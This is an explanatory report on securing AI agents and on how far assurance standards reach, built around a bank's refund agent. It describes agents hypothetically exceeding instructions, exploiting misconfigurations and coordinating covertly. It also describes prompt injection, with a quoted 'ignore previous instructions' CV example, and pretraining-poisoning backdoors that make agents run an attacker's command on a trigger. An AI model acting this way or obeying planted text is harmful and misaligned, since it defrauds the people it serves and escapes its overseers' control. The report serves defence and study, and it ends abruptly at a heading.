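# Secure-by-design principles for AI systems, and how far AI assurance tools cover security

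## What secure by design and AI assurance mean

Secure by design means that the maker of a computer system prevents whole classes of attack through the system's structure and development process, and takes responsibility for the result. AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system deserves trust, and communicating the findings to people who did not build it. Both ideas come from older fields, software security and accountancy respectively, and need some adapting to fit AI.

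Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle its customer inbox. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as email, files or code to carry out tasks. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A customer writes to say that a shop charged them twice. The agent reads the email, looks up the account and, if the records support the complaint, uses a tool to issue a refund. Anyone can write to that inbox, including people trying to get money the bank does not owe them.

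How should the bank and its suppliers build such a system securely? If they built it badly, would the questionnaires, audits and testing software that companies use to vouch for AI systems reveal the flaws?

### What there is to protect

Specialists usually divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder described the corresponding violations as unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use.

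Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the information. The bank loses it if the agent forwards one customer's letters to another. Integrity means only authorised people can change the information or what the system does with it. It fails when a sentence buried in an email causes the agent to pay a refund that the records do not support. Availability means authorised people can use the system when they need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an easy way to attack availability, in which an attacker plants a short text telling the model to do a time-consuming task before it answers, so real customers have to wait.

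Saltzer and Schroeder added that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. The bank's attacker, for example, may be a customer with every right to send email. A threat model is an explicit statement of such assumptions, covering what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can do. The bank might aim to protect refund money and customer records from anyone with an email account, and assume that the attacker may know how the agent works but cannot reach the bank's own machines.

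They also pointed out that security is hard to demonstrate because its goal, preventing all unauthorised use, is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated". For example, it is easy to test that a refund tool pays refunds, but harder to show that it never pays the wrong person.

### From design principles to the maker's responsibility

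In 1974, Saltzer drew five design principles from Multics, an early multi-user computer system. In a paper a year later, he and Schroeder expanded the list to eight, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). The principles rest on the premise that nobody knows how to build a system without flaws, so designers need ways to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of the eight apply directly to the bank's agent.

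Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access that the task needs, mainly to limit damage. For example, if an AI agent can refund a charge only to the card that paid it, and only up to the amount charged, it can still go wrong, but the loss on each charge is limited to that amount.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to lock out someone entitled to it, who complains, and an engineer fixes the rule. If the system relied instead on rules that block access, an error would let the wrong person in and nobody would complain. So the bank does better to list the kinds of refund the agent may pay than to filter a list of suspicious phrases out of incoming mail.

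Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. The bank would check each refund separately and would be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this requires "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request", which is very hard to achieve with language models.

The remaining principles include keeping the protection mechanism small enough to inspect line by line, never relying on the secrecy of the design, and requiring two separate keys for sensitive actions. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all the principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one may still be sound, but it needs careful review.

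Principles like these guide designers but don't determine who pays when a maker ignores them. Customers mostly paid, because they had to install patches after someone found a flaw. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, urged makers to take on that burden themselves. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) describes a secure-by-design product as one that "reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who try to reach devices, data and connected infrastructure. It describes a secure-by-default product as one that ships with its safest settings already on. CISA compared those settings to seatbelts, which come with every new car at no extra charge.

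The agencies gave makers three principles:

- Take ownership of customers' security outcomes.
- Embrace "radical transparency and accountability", which includes publishing complete records of the product's known vulnerabilities.
- Lead from the top, because senior executives decide what a company spends its effort on.

In October 2023, agencies from six more countries joined an update that expressly covers makers of AI systems and models (CISA, 2023). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and its partners then published guidance specifically for AI, and CISA (2026) and others later published guidance for AI agents.

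The 2023 principles are broad recommendations, and no test settles whether a company has "taken ownership". The engineering argument for them is more precise. CISA conceded that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities, but observed that a large set of vulnerabilities comes from relatively few root causes. Removing a root cause therefore eliminates a whole class of vulnerabilities.

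SQL injection, an attack on databases, shows how this works. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a command of their own. A parameterised query, one of the fixes on CISA's list, passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes it and the developer does not have to guess what attackers will type.

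### Why machine learning strains these ideas

Views differ on how much of this applies to AI. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (August 2023), Lai and Spring made CISA's case that AI is a type of software and that its makers should start with ordinary good practice. They accepted that some problems specific to AI would remain, but thought these mattered mainly once the rest of the system was secure. Otherwise, an attacker who wants to change a model's output can break into the server it runs on. The Future of Life Institute's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) put more weight on security considerations unique to AI, and argued that some of them fall outside CISA's principles or require those principles to be reinterpreted.

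Lai and Spring's order of priorities seems right for a model that the public can't access. It fits the bank's agent less well, because the bank lets the public send text directly to the model, so an attacker doesn't need to break into anything.

Part of the difficulty is that programmers don't write the rules for a model's behaviour as they do for ordinary software. Training adjusts the numbers that make up the model, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. No line of code in the bank's agent defines a convincing complaint, for instance. Whoever supplies the examples therefore influences how the model behaves, and Vassilev and colleagues note that in most cases no single organisation controls all the data behind a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that a bank would probably buy.

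Language models add a problem with how they handle instructions. The bank's developers write something like "refund verified double charges", and the software combines this with the text of the incoming email in a single prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no security boundary inside that prompt. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence of tokens it receives. The article gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

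Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by enforcing the distinction a database makes between commands and data, but a language model makes no such distinction. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the email as untrusted or training the model to prioritise the bank's instructions, but David C thinks it very possible that they will never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. New kinds of model could overturn this forecast, but Vassilev and colleagues also found that current defences do not give full protection. They suggested that designers assume such attacks are possible wherever a model receives untrusted input.

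Complete mediation runs into trouble here because the refund request comes from the agent, which has permission to make it, and the refund tool cannot tell whether the bank's policy or a stranger's sentence produced the request. Security engineers have long called a privileged component that a less privileged party can steer in this way a "confused deputy", and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" ones. The article passes on a rule for dealing with this: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's privileges. The bank would never let a stranger operate its refund tool, so under this rule an agent that has just read a stranger's email should not operate it freely either. The product as the bank first imagined it breaks this rule.

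Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can change a faulty line of code and check the result, but no single line produces a model's faulty behaviour. The developer can train the model further on corrected examples, which may make the behaviour rarer but doesn't show that it has gone. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that as long as a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. They also report that the effects of tampering with a model can survive later safety training, and that outsiders may be unable to audit weights for hidden flaws the way they can often audit open-source code. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms that a person could read line by line. A model's weights can't be read that way, which is a good reason to put the bank's refund limits in ordinary code outside the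 model.

### The main attacks on AI systems

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model during training from attacks on a finished model. Data poisoning happens during training, and the other attacks below mostly happen afterwards.

- Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Someone who slipped doctored emails into the bank's training set might teach the agent to approve any complaint that contained a certain phrase.
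- Evasion is altering an input so that a finished model misreads it, often in ways that people would not notice. Researchers have altered stop signs so that image-recognition models took them for speed limit signs.
- Model theft is obtaining a model without permission, either by copying its weights or by sending it enough queries to reconstruct how it works. Whoever copies the weights has the model, and can search it for weaknesses where the bank will not see the attempts.
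- Privacy attacks draw out information about the data behind a model, for example whether a certain person's record was in the training set. In some cases the attacker recovers the text itself, such as names, email addresses or phone numbers.
- Prompt injection is placing text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is direct when the attacker is the one using the model, and indirect when the text waits in an email, web page or document that the model will later process.

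Indirect prompt injection is the main worry for the bank because it can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability, and because an attacker who influences an agent can make it act through its tools, not just produce bad text as a chatbot would. David C advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can call.

### What assurance is, and who provides it

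The bank's customers cannot inspect any of this, and its regulator will rarely have the time, so both rely on assurance. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides assurance into measuring how a system performs, evaluating the results against benchmarks or standards, and communicating the findings inside and outside the organisation.

Assurance depends heavily on who does the checking. In a self-assessment, the bank or the supplier of its agent examines its own system. In an outside audit, a separate organisation examines the evidence against stated criteria and reports its findings. In certification, a certifying body formally declares that a product or organisation meets a named standard. This declaration normally relies on an audit, so problems the auditor missed go undetected in certification too. Lawmakers use the term "conformity assessment" for the procedure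 that shows a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the law, either the maker or an outside body may carry it out.

Each of these needs a standard to check against. As the UK government put it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Standards for AI are still new. According to *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, the criteria for accrediting outside auditors are still evolving, and assurance for systems based on large language models is at a very early stage.

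An assurance tool is any questionnaire, framework, software or scoring method that people use to produce assurance. A questionnaire might check whether the bank has a written policy on AI incidents, while a software tool might send the agent thousands of hostile emails and count the refunds that result. The bank could answer the questionnaire honestly, score full marks, and still lose money to a hostile email.

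The UK guide describes six techniques, including risk assessment, bias audit and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification). It presents none of them as a test against an attacker, though the list is only a sample. It calls secure data and systems a "key baseline requirement" and refers readers to the National Cyber Security Centre, including its Cyber Essentials certificate for organisations. That baseline is reasonable, but a certificate for the bank's general cyber security gives little information about the risk from an email that the bank wants its agent to read.

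Saltzer and Schroeder's negative requirement applies to the assessor as much as to the designer. An auditor can record which protections exist and which attacks failed, but not the attacks that nobody thought to try. Anyone relying on a favourable report about the bank's agent therefore needs to know which threats the assessor considered, and whether a hostile email was among them.

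## What official guidelines and standards ask of AI developers

Between November 2023 and October 2026, governments and standards bodies published documents on building AI systems securely. The early ones gave advice, and some later ones turned parts of that advice into requirements that an outsider could check. Many of the documents call for restricting what an AI system can do through its tools, which matters a great deal to the bank.

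### The 2023 guidelines

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA led the work on the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* and published them with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies in November 2023. The guidelines are mainly for companies that build products on a model hosted by another organisation, as the bank's supplier probably does. The agencies argue that users of such products rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks, so a component's provider should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. A provider that can't remove a risk should tell users what they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

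The advice follows a system through four stages:

- Design: the provider checks that AI is the right way to do the task, works out what an attacker might try, and chooses a model with those threats in mind.
- Development: it vets suppliers, keeps track of its models, data and prompts, and documents how it made them.
- Deployment: it protects the model and the machines that run it, prepares for incidents, and releases the system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).
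- Operation and maintenance: it logs and monitors the running system, manages updates, and shares what it learns.

Some of this advice is quite specific. Users should have to opt in to riskier capabilities, and customers should get good audit logs at no extra charge so that they can investigate incidents. On the AI's use of tools, though, the agencies wrote only that "you apply appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. A bank that capped each refund at £50 and a bank that capped it at £5,000 could both call their restrictions appropriate. The advice is useful because it prompts designers to consider a cap, but an auditor couldn't use it to fail anyone.

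### From a UK code to a European Standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical specification on the same subject, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. According to Wired-Gov, the standard builds on both the UK code and the 2023 guidelines, and the UK plans to update its code to match. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still shows its origin in the UK code, because its definition of end-users refers to what developers should do under "the voluntary Code".

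When the specification became a European Standard, ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation. The standard does not bind companies by itself, though a customer can write it into a contract.

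ETSI divides the subject into five phases and 13 principles. Each principle contains numbered provisions, 72 in all (51 main provisions and 21 sub-provisions).

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks; 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
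| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 | 22 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 2 |

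In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation that claims to conform must meet every requirement that applies to it, but may depart from a recommendation that doesn't suit its system. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should".

The choice between "shall" and "should" has some odd results. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, but only one of the five on human responsibility is. Developers and operators are required to test a system before it goes into use, but only advised to hire independent testers for security. Operators are required to log what the system and its users do, but only advised to analyse the logs for signs of a breach. The bank could therefore meet the logging requirement by keeping a complete record of fraudulent refunds, even if nobody read it.

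Similarly, the ETSI standard says developers and operators "shall" analyse the threats to their systems, but only that they "should" cover attacks specific to AI. Its examples of such attacks are data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about training data. The standard mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but in none of its 72 provisions. A separate requirement that systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks" covers it, since ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. Researchers who score frameworks against lists of threats have to decide how much credit to give such general wording.

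Most of the duties fall on three kinds of organisation. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. One organisation can hold several roles. The company that trained the bank's model is a developer. The bank is the system operator and the custodian of its customers' records, and it is also a developer if it adapts the system to its inbox.

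With so many parties involved, each could assume that another had dealt with a problem. ETSI therefore requires developers to tell operators about any threat they can't resolve, and operators to pass the warning on to end-users. A supplier that can't rule out prompt injection would have to tell the bank. This is one of the more useful requirements in the standard, because the bank can then limit what the model can do before anything goes wrong.

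### NIST's additions to ordinary software practice

In the US, NIST has mostly extended frameworks that software makers already use. Its Special Publication 800-218A, from July 2024, builds on the Secure Software Development Framework, a list of practices for producing software with fewer vulnerabilities. The original framework includes protecting source code from tampering, reviewing it, and responding to reported flaws.

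SP 800-218A adds tasks for protecting training data and model weights from unauthorised access and changes, and a practice of confirming data's integrity before using it to train or test a model. It also adapts existing tasks so that a developer's threat modelling covers poisoned data and stolen weights. NIST limited the publication to developing models and building them into other software, so it doesn't cover running the finished system. The bank could use it mainly as a list of questions for its supplier.

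Two other NIST projects, the Cyber AI Profile and a set of control overlays, are closer to everyday practice. The Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The overlays select controls from NIST's large catalogue of security controls and adjust them for a particular use of AI. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for five uses, including single agents and systems of several agents. The single-agent overlay would be the closest match for the bank, and an auditor would find a list of named controls easier to work through than a set of principles.

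### The May 2026 guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published guidance specifically on AI agents. Its detailed advice is stricter than the central message reported in CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, which is that agents don't need a new security discipline and organisations should bring them into the frameworks they already have.

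The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes five kinds of risk. An agent may have too much access. Its makers may have designed or configured it badly. It may pursue its goal in ways they didn't expect. An error in one agent may spread to others that rely on it. Finally, when many agents and tools contribute to a bad decision, people may be unable to work out which of them caused it.

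One of the scenarios closely resembles the bank's case. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. It adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's access, and the system checks permissions only once, at start-up, then reuses the result. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore use account functions that should require a fresh check for every request. Because the agent is poorly isolated from other agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

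The attack in this example succeeds because the organisation broke the rule of complete mediation. The attacker doesn't have to fool a language model, and a conventional program with the same flaw would have failed in much the same way. This supports the agencies' advice that organisations start with the security principles they already know.

Many of the recommended practices limit what a compromised agent can do. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, so that the system can distinguish it from an impostor, and only the permissions required for its approved tasks. Agents should have no write access to logs, so that they cannot erase evidence of their actions. A person should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers, rather than the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. TechInformed reports that the agencies' examples of such actions include system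 resets and the deletion of critical records.

Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The bank might hold each refund for a day so that staff can cancel a bad one (reversibility), limit the total refunded each day (containment), and keep enough trained staff to run the inbox if the agent has to stop (resilience). Each measure adds expense or delay, which reduces the savings that made the agent attractive.

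The advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would trouble the bank most. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a national edition from July, contains the same restriction. Taken literally, it rules out an agent that reads account records and pays out money. But the agencies also recommend that both a person and several agents approve high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect some riskier uses. The bank could come closer to the advice by having the agent read the complaint and prepare a refund for an employee to approve. The guidance's conclusion, quoted by ASIS International, recommends deploying agents incrementally, so the bank could also start this way and extend the agent's authority later.

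### Agents that break the rules unprompted

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA addressed the risk of agents going beyond their instructions, which, unlike prompt injection, requires no outside attacker. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) where most people would write AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models.

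The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If a hostile email makes the bank's agent pay a refund, the agencies count the payment as instructed, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. It would be a control incident if the agent refunded everyone who complained, against the bank's policy, because it had discovered that this was the fastest way to empty the inbox. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. An investigator would look for an attacker in the first case and for a fault in the agent's goals or training in the second.

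Several of the technical controls are familiar, such as giving agents the least access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and sending necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. Developers should also limit communication between agents to intended channels, to prevent unauthorised coordination. One practice that goes further than the May guidance is to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This adds the agent itself to the threat model, alongside people trying to misuse the system.

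The remaining practices cover incident response. Developers should test the monitors meant to detect incidents, keep evidence, and be able to shut the activity down. Before restarting an agent, they should verify and strengthen its containment. They should also notify the government and share information publicly.

These practices will probably change. The agencies expect new technical solutions to alter the details. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a November report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, and the report lists updates to NIST's general incident response guidelines as future work.

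### One provision applied to the bank

When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, provision 5.1.2-6 of EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to ensure that its permissions on those other systems are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". This is more specific than the 2023 advice to apply appropriate restrictions.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) says that an agent's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can coerce them. It recommends assessing every possible state of the model, including those its designers never expected, and asking what would happen if the agent used its tools in the wrong order. It also suggests giving a security specialist the full list of permissions and asking what harm they could do with those permissions. This exercise applies David C's advice to assume that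 the attacker controls every tool.

Suppose the bank lets its agent read incoming mail, look up the account of the customer who wrote, and refund a charge to the card that paid it. Ordinary code outside the model limits each refund to £100 and the number of refunds to 200 a day. The bank could show an auditor:

- a list of the agent's permissions, taken from the live system and not from a design document;
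- a note of the task that each permission serves;
- a risk assessment from before the launch, with an update for each later change of settings;
- test records in which the refund tool refuses a different card, a refund of £101, and the 201st refund of the day.

An auditor can use this evidence to find failures. For example, if the live system also lets the agent change customers' addresses, and no task on the list needs that, the bank has broken the provision.

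Other questions remain matters of judgement. The bank decides what the agent is for, and if it describes the job as "resolving complaints" rather than "refunding double charges", changing an address starts to look necessary. The size of the limits is also a matter of judgement. At £100 a refund and 200 refunds a day, the agent can lose at most £20,000 a day. An auditor can confirm that figure, but ETSI gives no way to decide whether it is too high, and another provision lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk. ETSI also sets no standard for how thorough the risk assessment must be.

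The provision limits how much a successful attack can cost, but it can't tell the bank how often attacks will succeed.

### Are the provisions too general to verify?

Much of EN 304 223 arguably leaves a lot to judgement. Provision 5.1.2-2, for example, requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, but ETSI doesn't specify which attacks, or what proportion of them a system may fail to stop. Almost any agent could pass if "withstand" means making a reasonable effort, but perhaps no agent that reads strangers' email could pass if it means stopping every attack, since the NCSC doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection.

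ETSI has been somewhat inconsistent about how much security the standard provides. When ETSI (2026) announced it in January, the chair of the responsible committee said the work meant that organisations "can have full confidence in AI systems" that are secure by design. But the evidence better supports the warning in the standard itself that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

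The main reply to the objection is that a baseline has to fit many different systems. ETSI's guide applies the provisions to a hospital chatbot that books appointments, a fraud detector that examines transactions, and a small organisation developing a language model for legal work. A limit on refunds would be irrelevant to all three. ETSI also allows organisations to meet the provisions by methods other than those in the guide, so a developer with a better defence can use it without waiting for a new edition. General wording can still be useful in procurement. The AI Standards Hub expects organisations to refer to the baseline in supplier requirements and to find it easier to produce audit evidence.

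The guide does not explain how to verify conformity, which ETSI left to a separate document, TS 104 216. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. ETSI has taken a similar approach to internet-connected consumer devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains that the standard for these devices also sets outcomes without prescribing how to achieve them, and that a companion specification provides a method for assessing products against it. Germany's federal cybersecurity office said that this makes test results comparable.

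AI systems will be harder to test than most of those devices. The device standard targets elementary weaknesses such as easily guessable passwords, which a tester can rule out by checking the device's password rules. Withstanding hostile text is a negative requirement in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, so a test method can make results comparable by specifying which attacks every tester tries, but it can't show that other attacks would fail. Models also change after the test, so a further specification, TS 104 008 (ETSI, 2026), sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment on the grounds that one-time audits no longer suffice.

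The objection is weakest against the more administrative provisions. An outsider can easily check whether a developer has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities or released cryptographic hashes, short codes that show whether a model file has changed. But these checks reveal little about whether a hostile email would fool the bank's agent. For the bank, the provision on permissions may be the most useful of the 72, because an auditor can test the limits on the agent's permissions directly, and those limits hold even when someone has fooled the model.

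## Securing training data, software components and model weights

An attacker can compromise the bank's agent before it reads any email by tampering with the model or the software around it. Each stage of producing a model either brings in outside material or creates something worth stealing.

| Stage | What comes in | What can go wrong | Main controls | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages, bought datasets, customer records | Someone plants poisoned documents | Trusted sources, filtering | Poisoned text can look ordinary |
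| Training | Software packages, build tools, existing models | A malicious package steals passwords or alters the model | Fixed versions, limited access | The approved version may already be malicious |
| Storage | The finished weights | A thief copies them, or an intruder replaces them | Restricted access, encryption, signatures | Insiders and well-funded states may get through |
| Release | Model files and updates | A customer loads a fake or booby-trapped file | Safe file formats, signature checks | A valid signature can cover a poisoned model |

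### Poisoning the training data

Companies train language models on text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page might supply training data. Poisoned text can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary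 text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase.

The team trained 72 models. 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. One possible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

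Gibberish is fairly harmless, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number required.

Poisoning training data can be cheap. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever trains on them downloads the contents later. An attacker can buy an expired domain and change what the listed addresses return. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that such an attack could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, for about $60. If the list includes a hash of each item, the downloader can detect later changes, but not content that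 was already poisoned when it was listed.

Website comments offer another way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many would survive the journey from web page to training set. They found comment systems on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 pages. When they inserted their own comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that remove poor or non-English pages. The overall chance is therefore

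0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the final set, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting. The number may be higher because the team didn't post on live sites, where logins and moderators would stop some comments. Using the same method, the team ruled out advertisements as a route because crawlers don't collect their text.

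An October 2026 experiment on agents is the most worrying for the bank. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would turn up naturally on that company's computers.

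The researchers gave the agents each test request 32 times. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, and the smallest for 13.1%. The agents almost never issued it without the trigger. Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, since poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. A similar trigger for the bank's agent might be the bank's own name, which appears in much of its mail.

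The 92.7% figure comes from training with about 500,000 poisoned documents. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues found, an attacker relying on website comments would have to try more than 350 million pages to place that many. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a less effective trigger, a rare string of symbols. In that single training run, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% for the same trigger with about 500,000 documents.

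The effect of model size differed between studies. Size made little difference to the gibberish backdoor, but Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a rival, and found that later clean training removed more of this bias from larger models. Models with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, and those with 709 million kept under 15%. The three teams taught different behaviours using different kinds of document, and none of their models came close to the size of the leading commercial ones, so it is too early to say whether size makes a model safer.

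The percentage of poisoned data does matter if the attacker only wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative increase Δ in a model's perplexity, which is a measure of how badly it predicts text, as the poisoned share ε of its training data rose. The results roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of damage by adding clean data, which didn't work against the gibberish backdoor.

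Developers can favour trusted sources, filter out suspicious text and keep a verified clean sample for comparison. But if a few hundred documents can cause harm, a filter has to catch nearly all of them, and Hu and colleagues' documents had no unusual format to detect. The researchers consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect and to give the agent only the access it needs. The bank's refund limits would also cap the loss from a poisoned model.

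### Software that enters during training

Training and running a model require a lot of software that the developer didn't write, such as packages for handling data and tools for building and testing the product. A package normally has the same access as the program that loads it, so a malicious one can read passwords, change training data or copy the model's weights.

Security tools carry this risk too. In March 2026, attackers reportedly compromised both Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. A scanner is an attractive target because developers often run it automatically whenever they build their product, sometimes on a machine that also holds the keys for publishing it. An attacker who adds malicious code to the scanner's latest version can steal those keys from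 teams that update. With the keys to a popular package, the attacker can publish a malicious version under the package's real name, which users will install as a routine update.

Developers can apply the principle of least privilege by giving each tool only the access it needs. A scanner needs to read the code but doesn't need the publishing keys, so they can run it on a separate machine from the keys. They can also "pin" each tool to an exact version, identified by its hash, so that a new release stays out of the build until someone approves it. Pinning doesn't help if the approved version is already malicious, and it can delay security fixes.

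### Model files that run code

Some model file formats can carry instructions as well as numbers. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which developers have long used for models. A pickle file contains a series of steps for rebuilding the saved object, and these steps can include calls to named functions. An attacker can add a step that calls a function for running system commands. The attacker's command then runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

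Safetensors, a format designed for weights, cannot contain instructions for the loading program to call a function. Each file has a header that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in much the same way, by handling input only as data.

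A developer who must keep using pickle can choose a loader that permits only a short list of harmless functions. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults and is safer than scanning the file for functions known to be dangerous.

A safe file format doesn't make the weights trustworthy. Some models also come with separate program files that the user has to run, so a bank that requires weights in the safetensors format could still run an attacker's code if it didn't check those files.

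### Hashes, signatures and provenance

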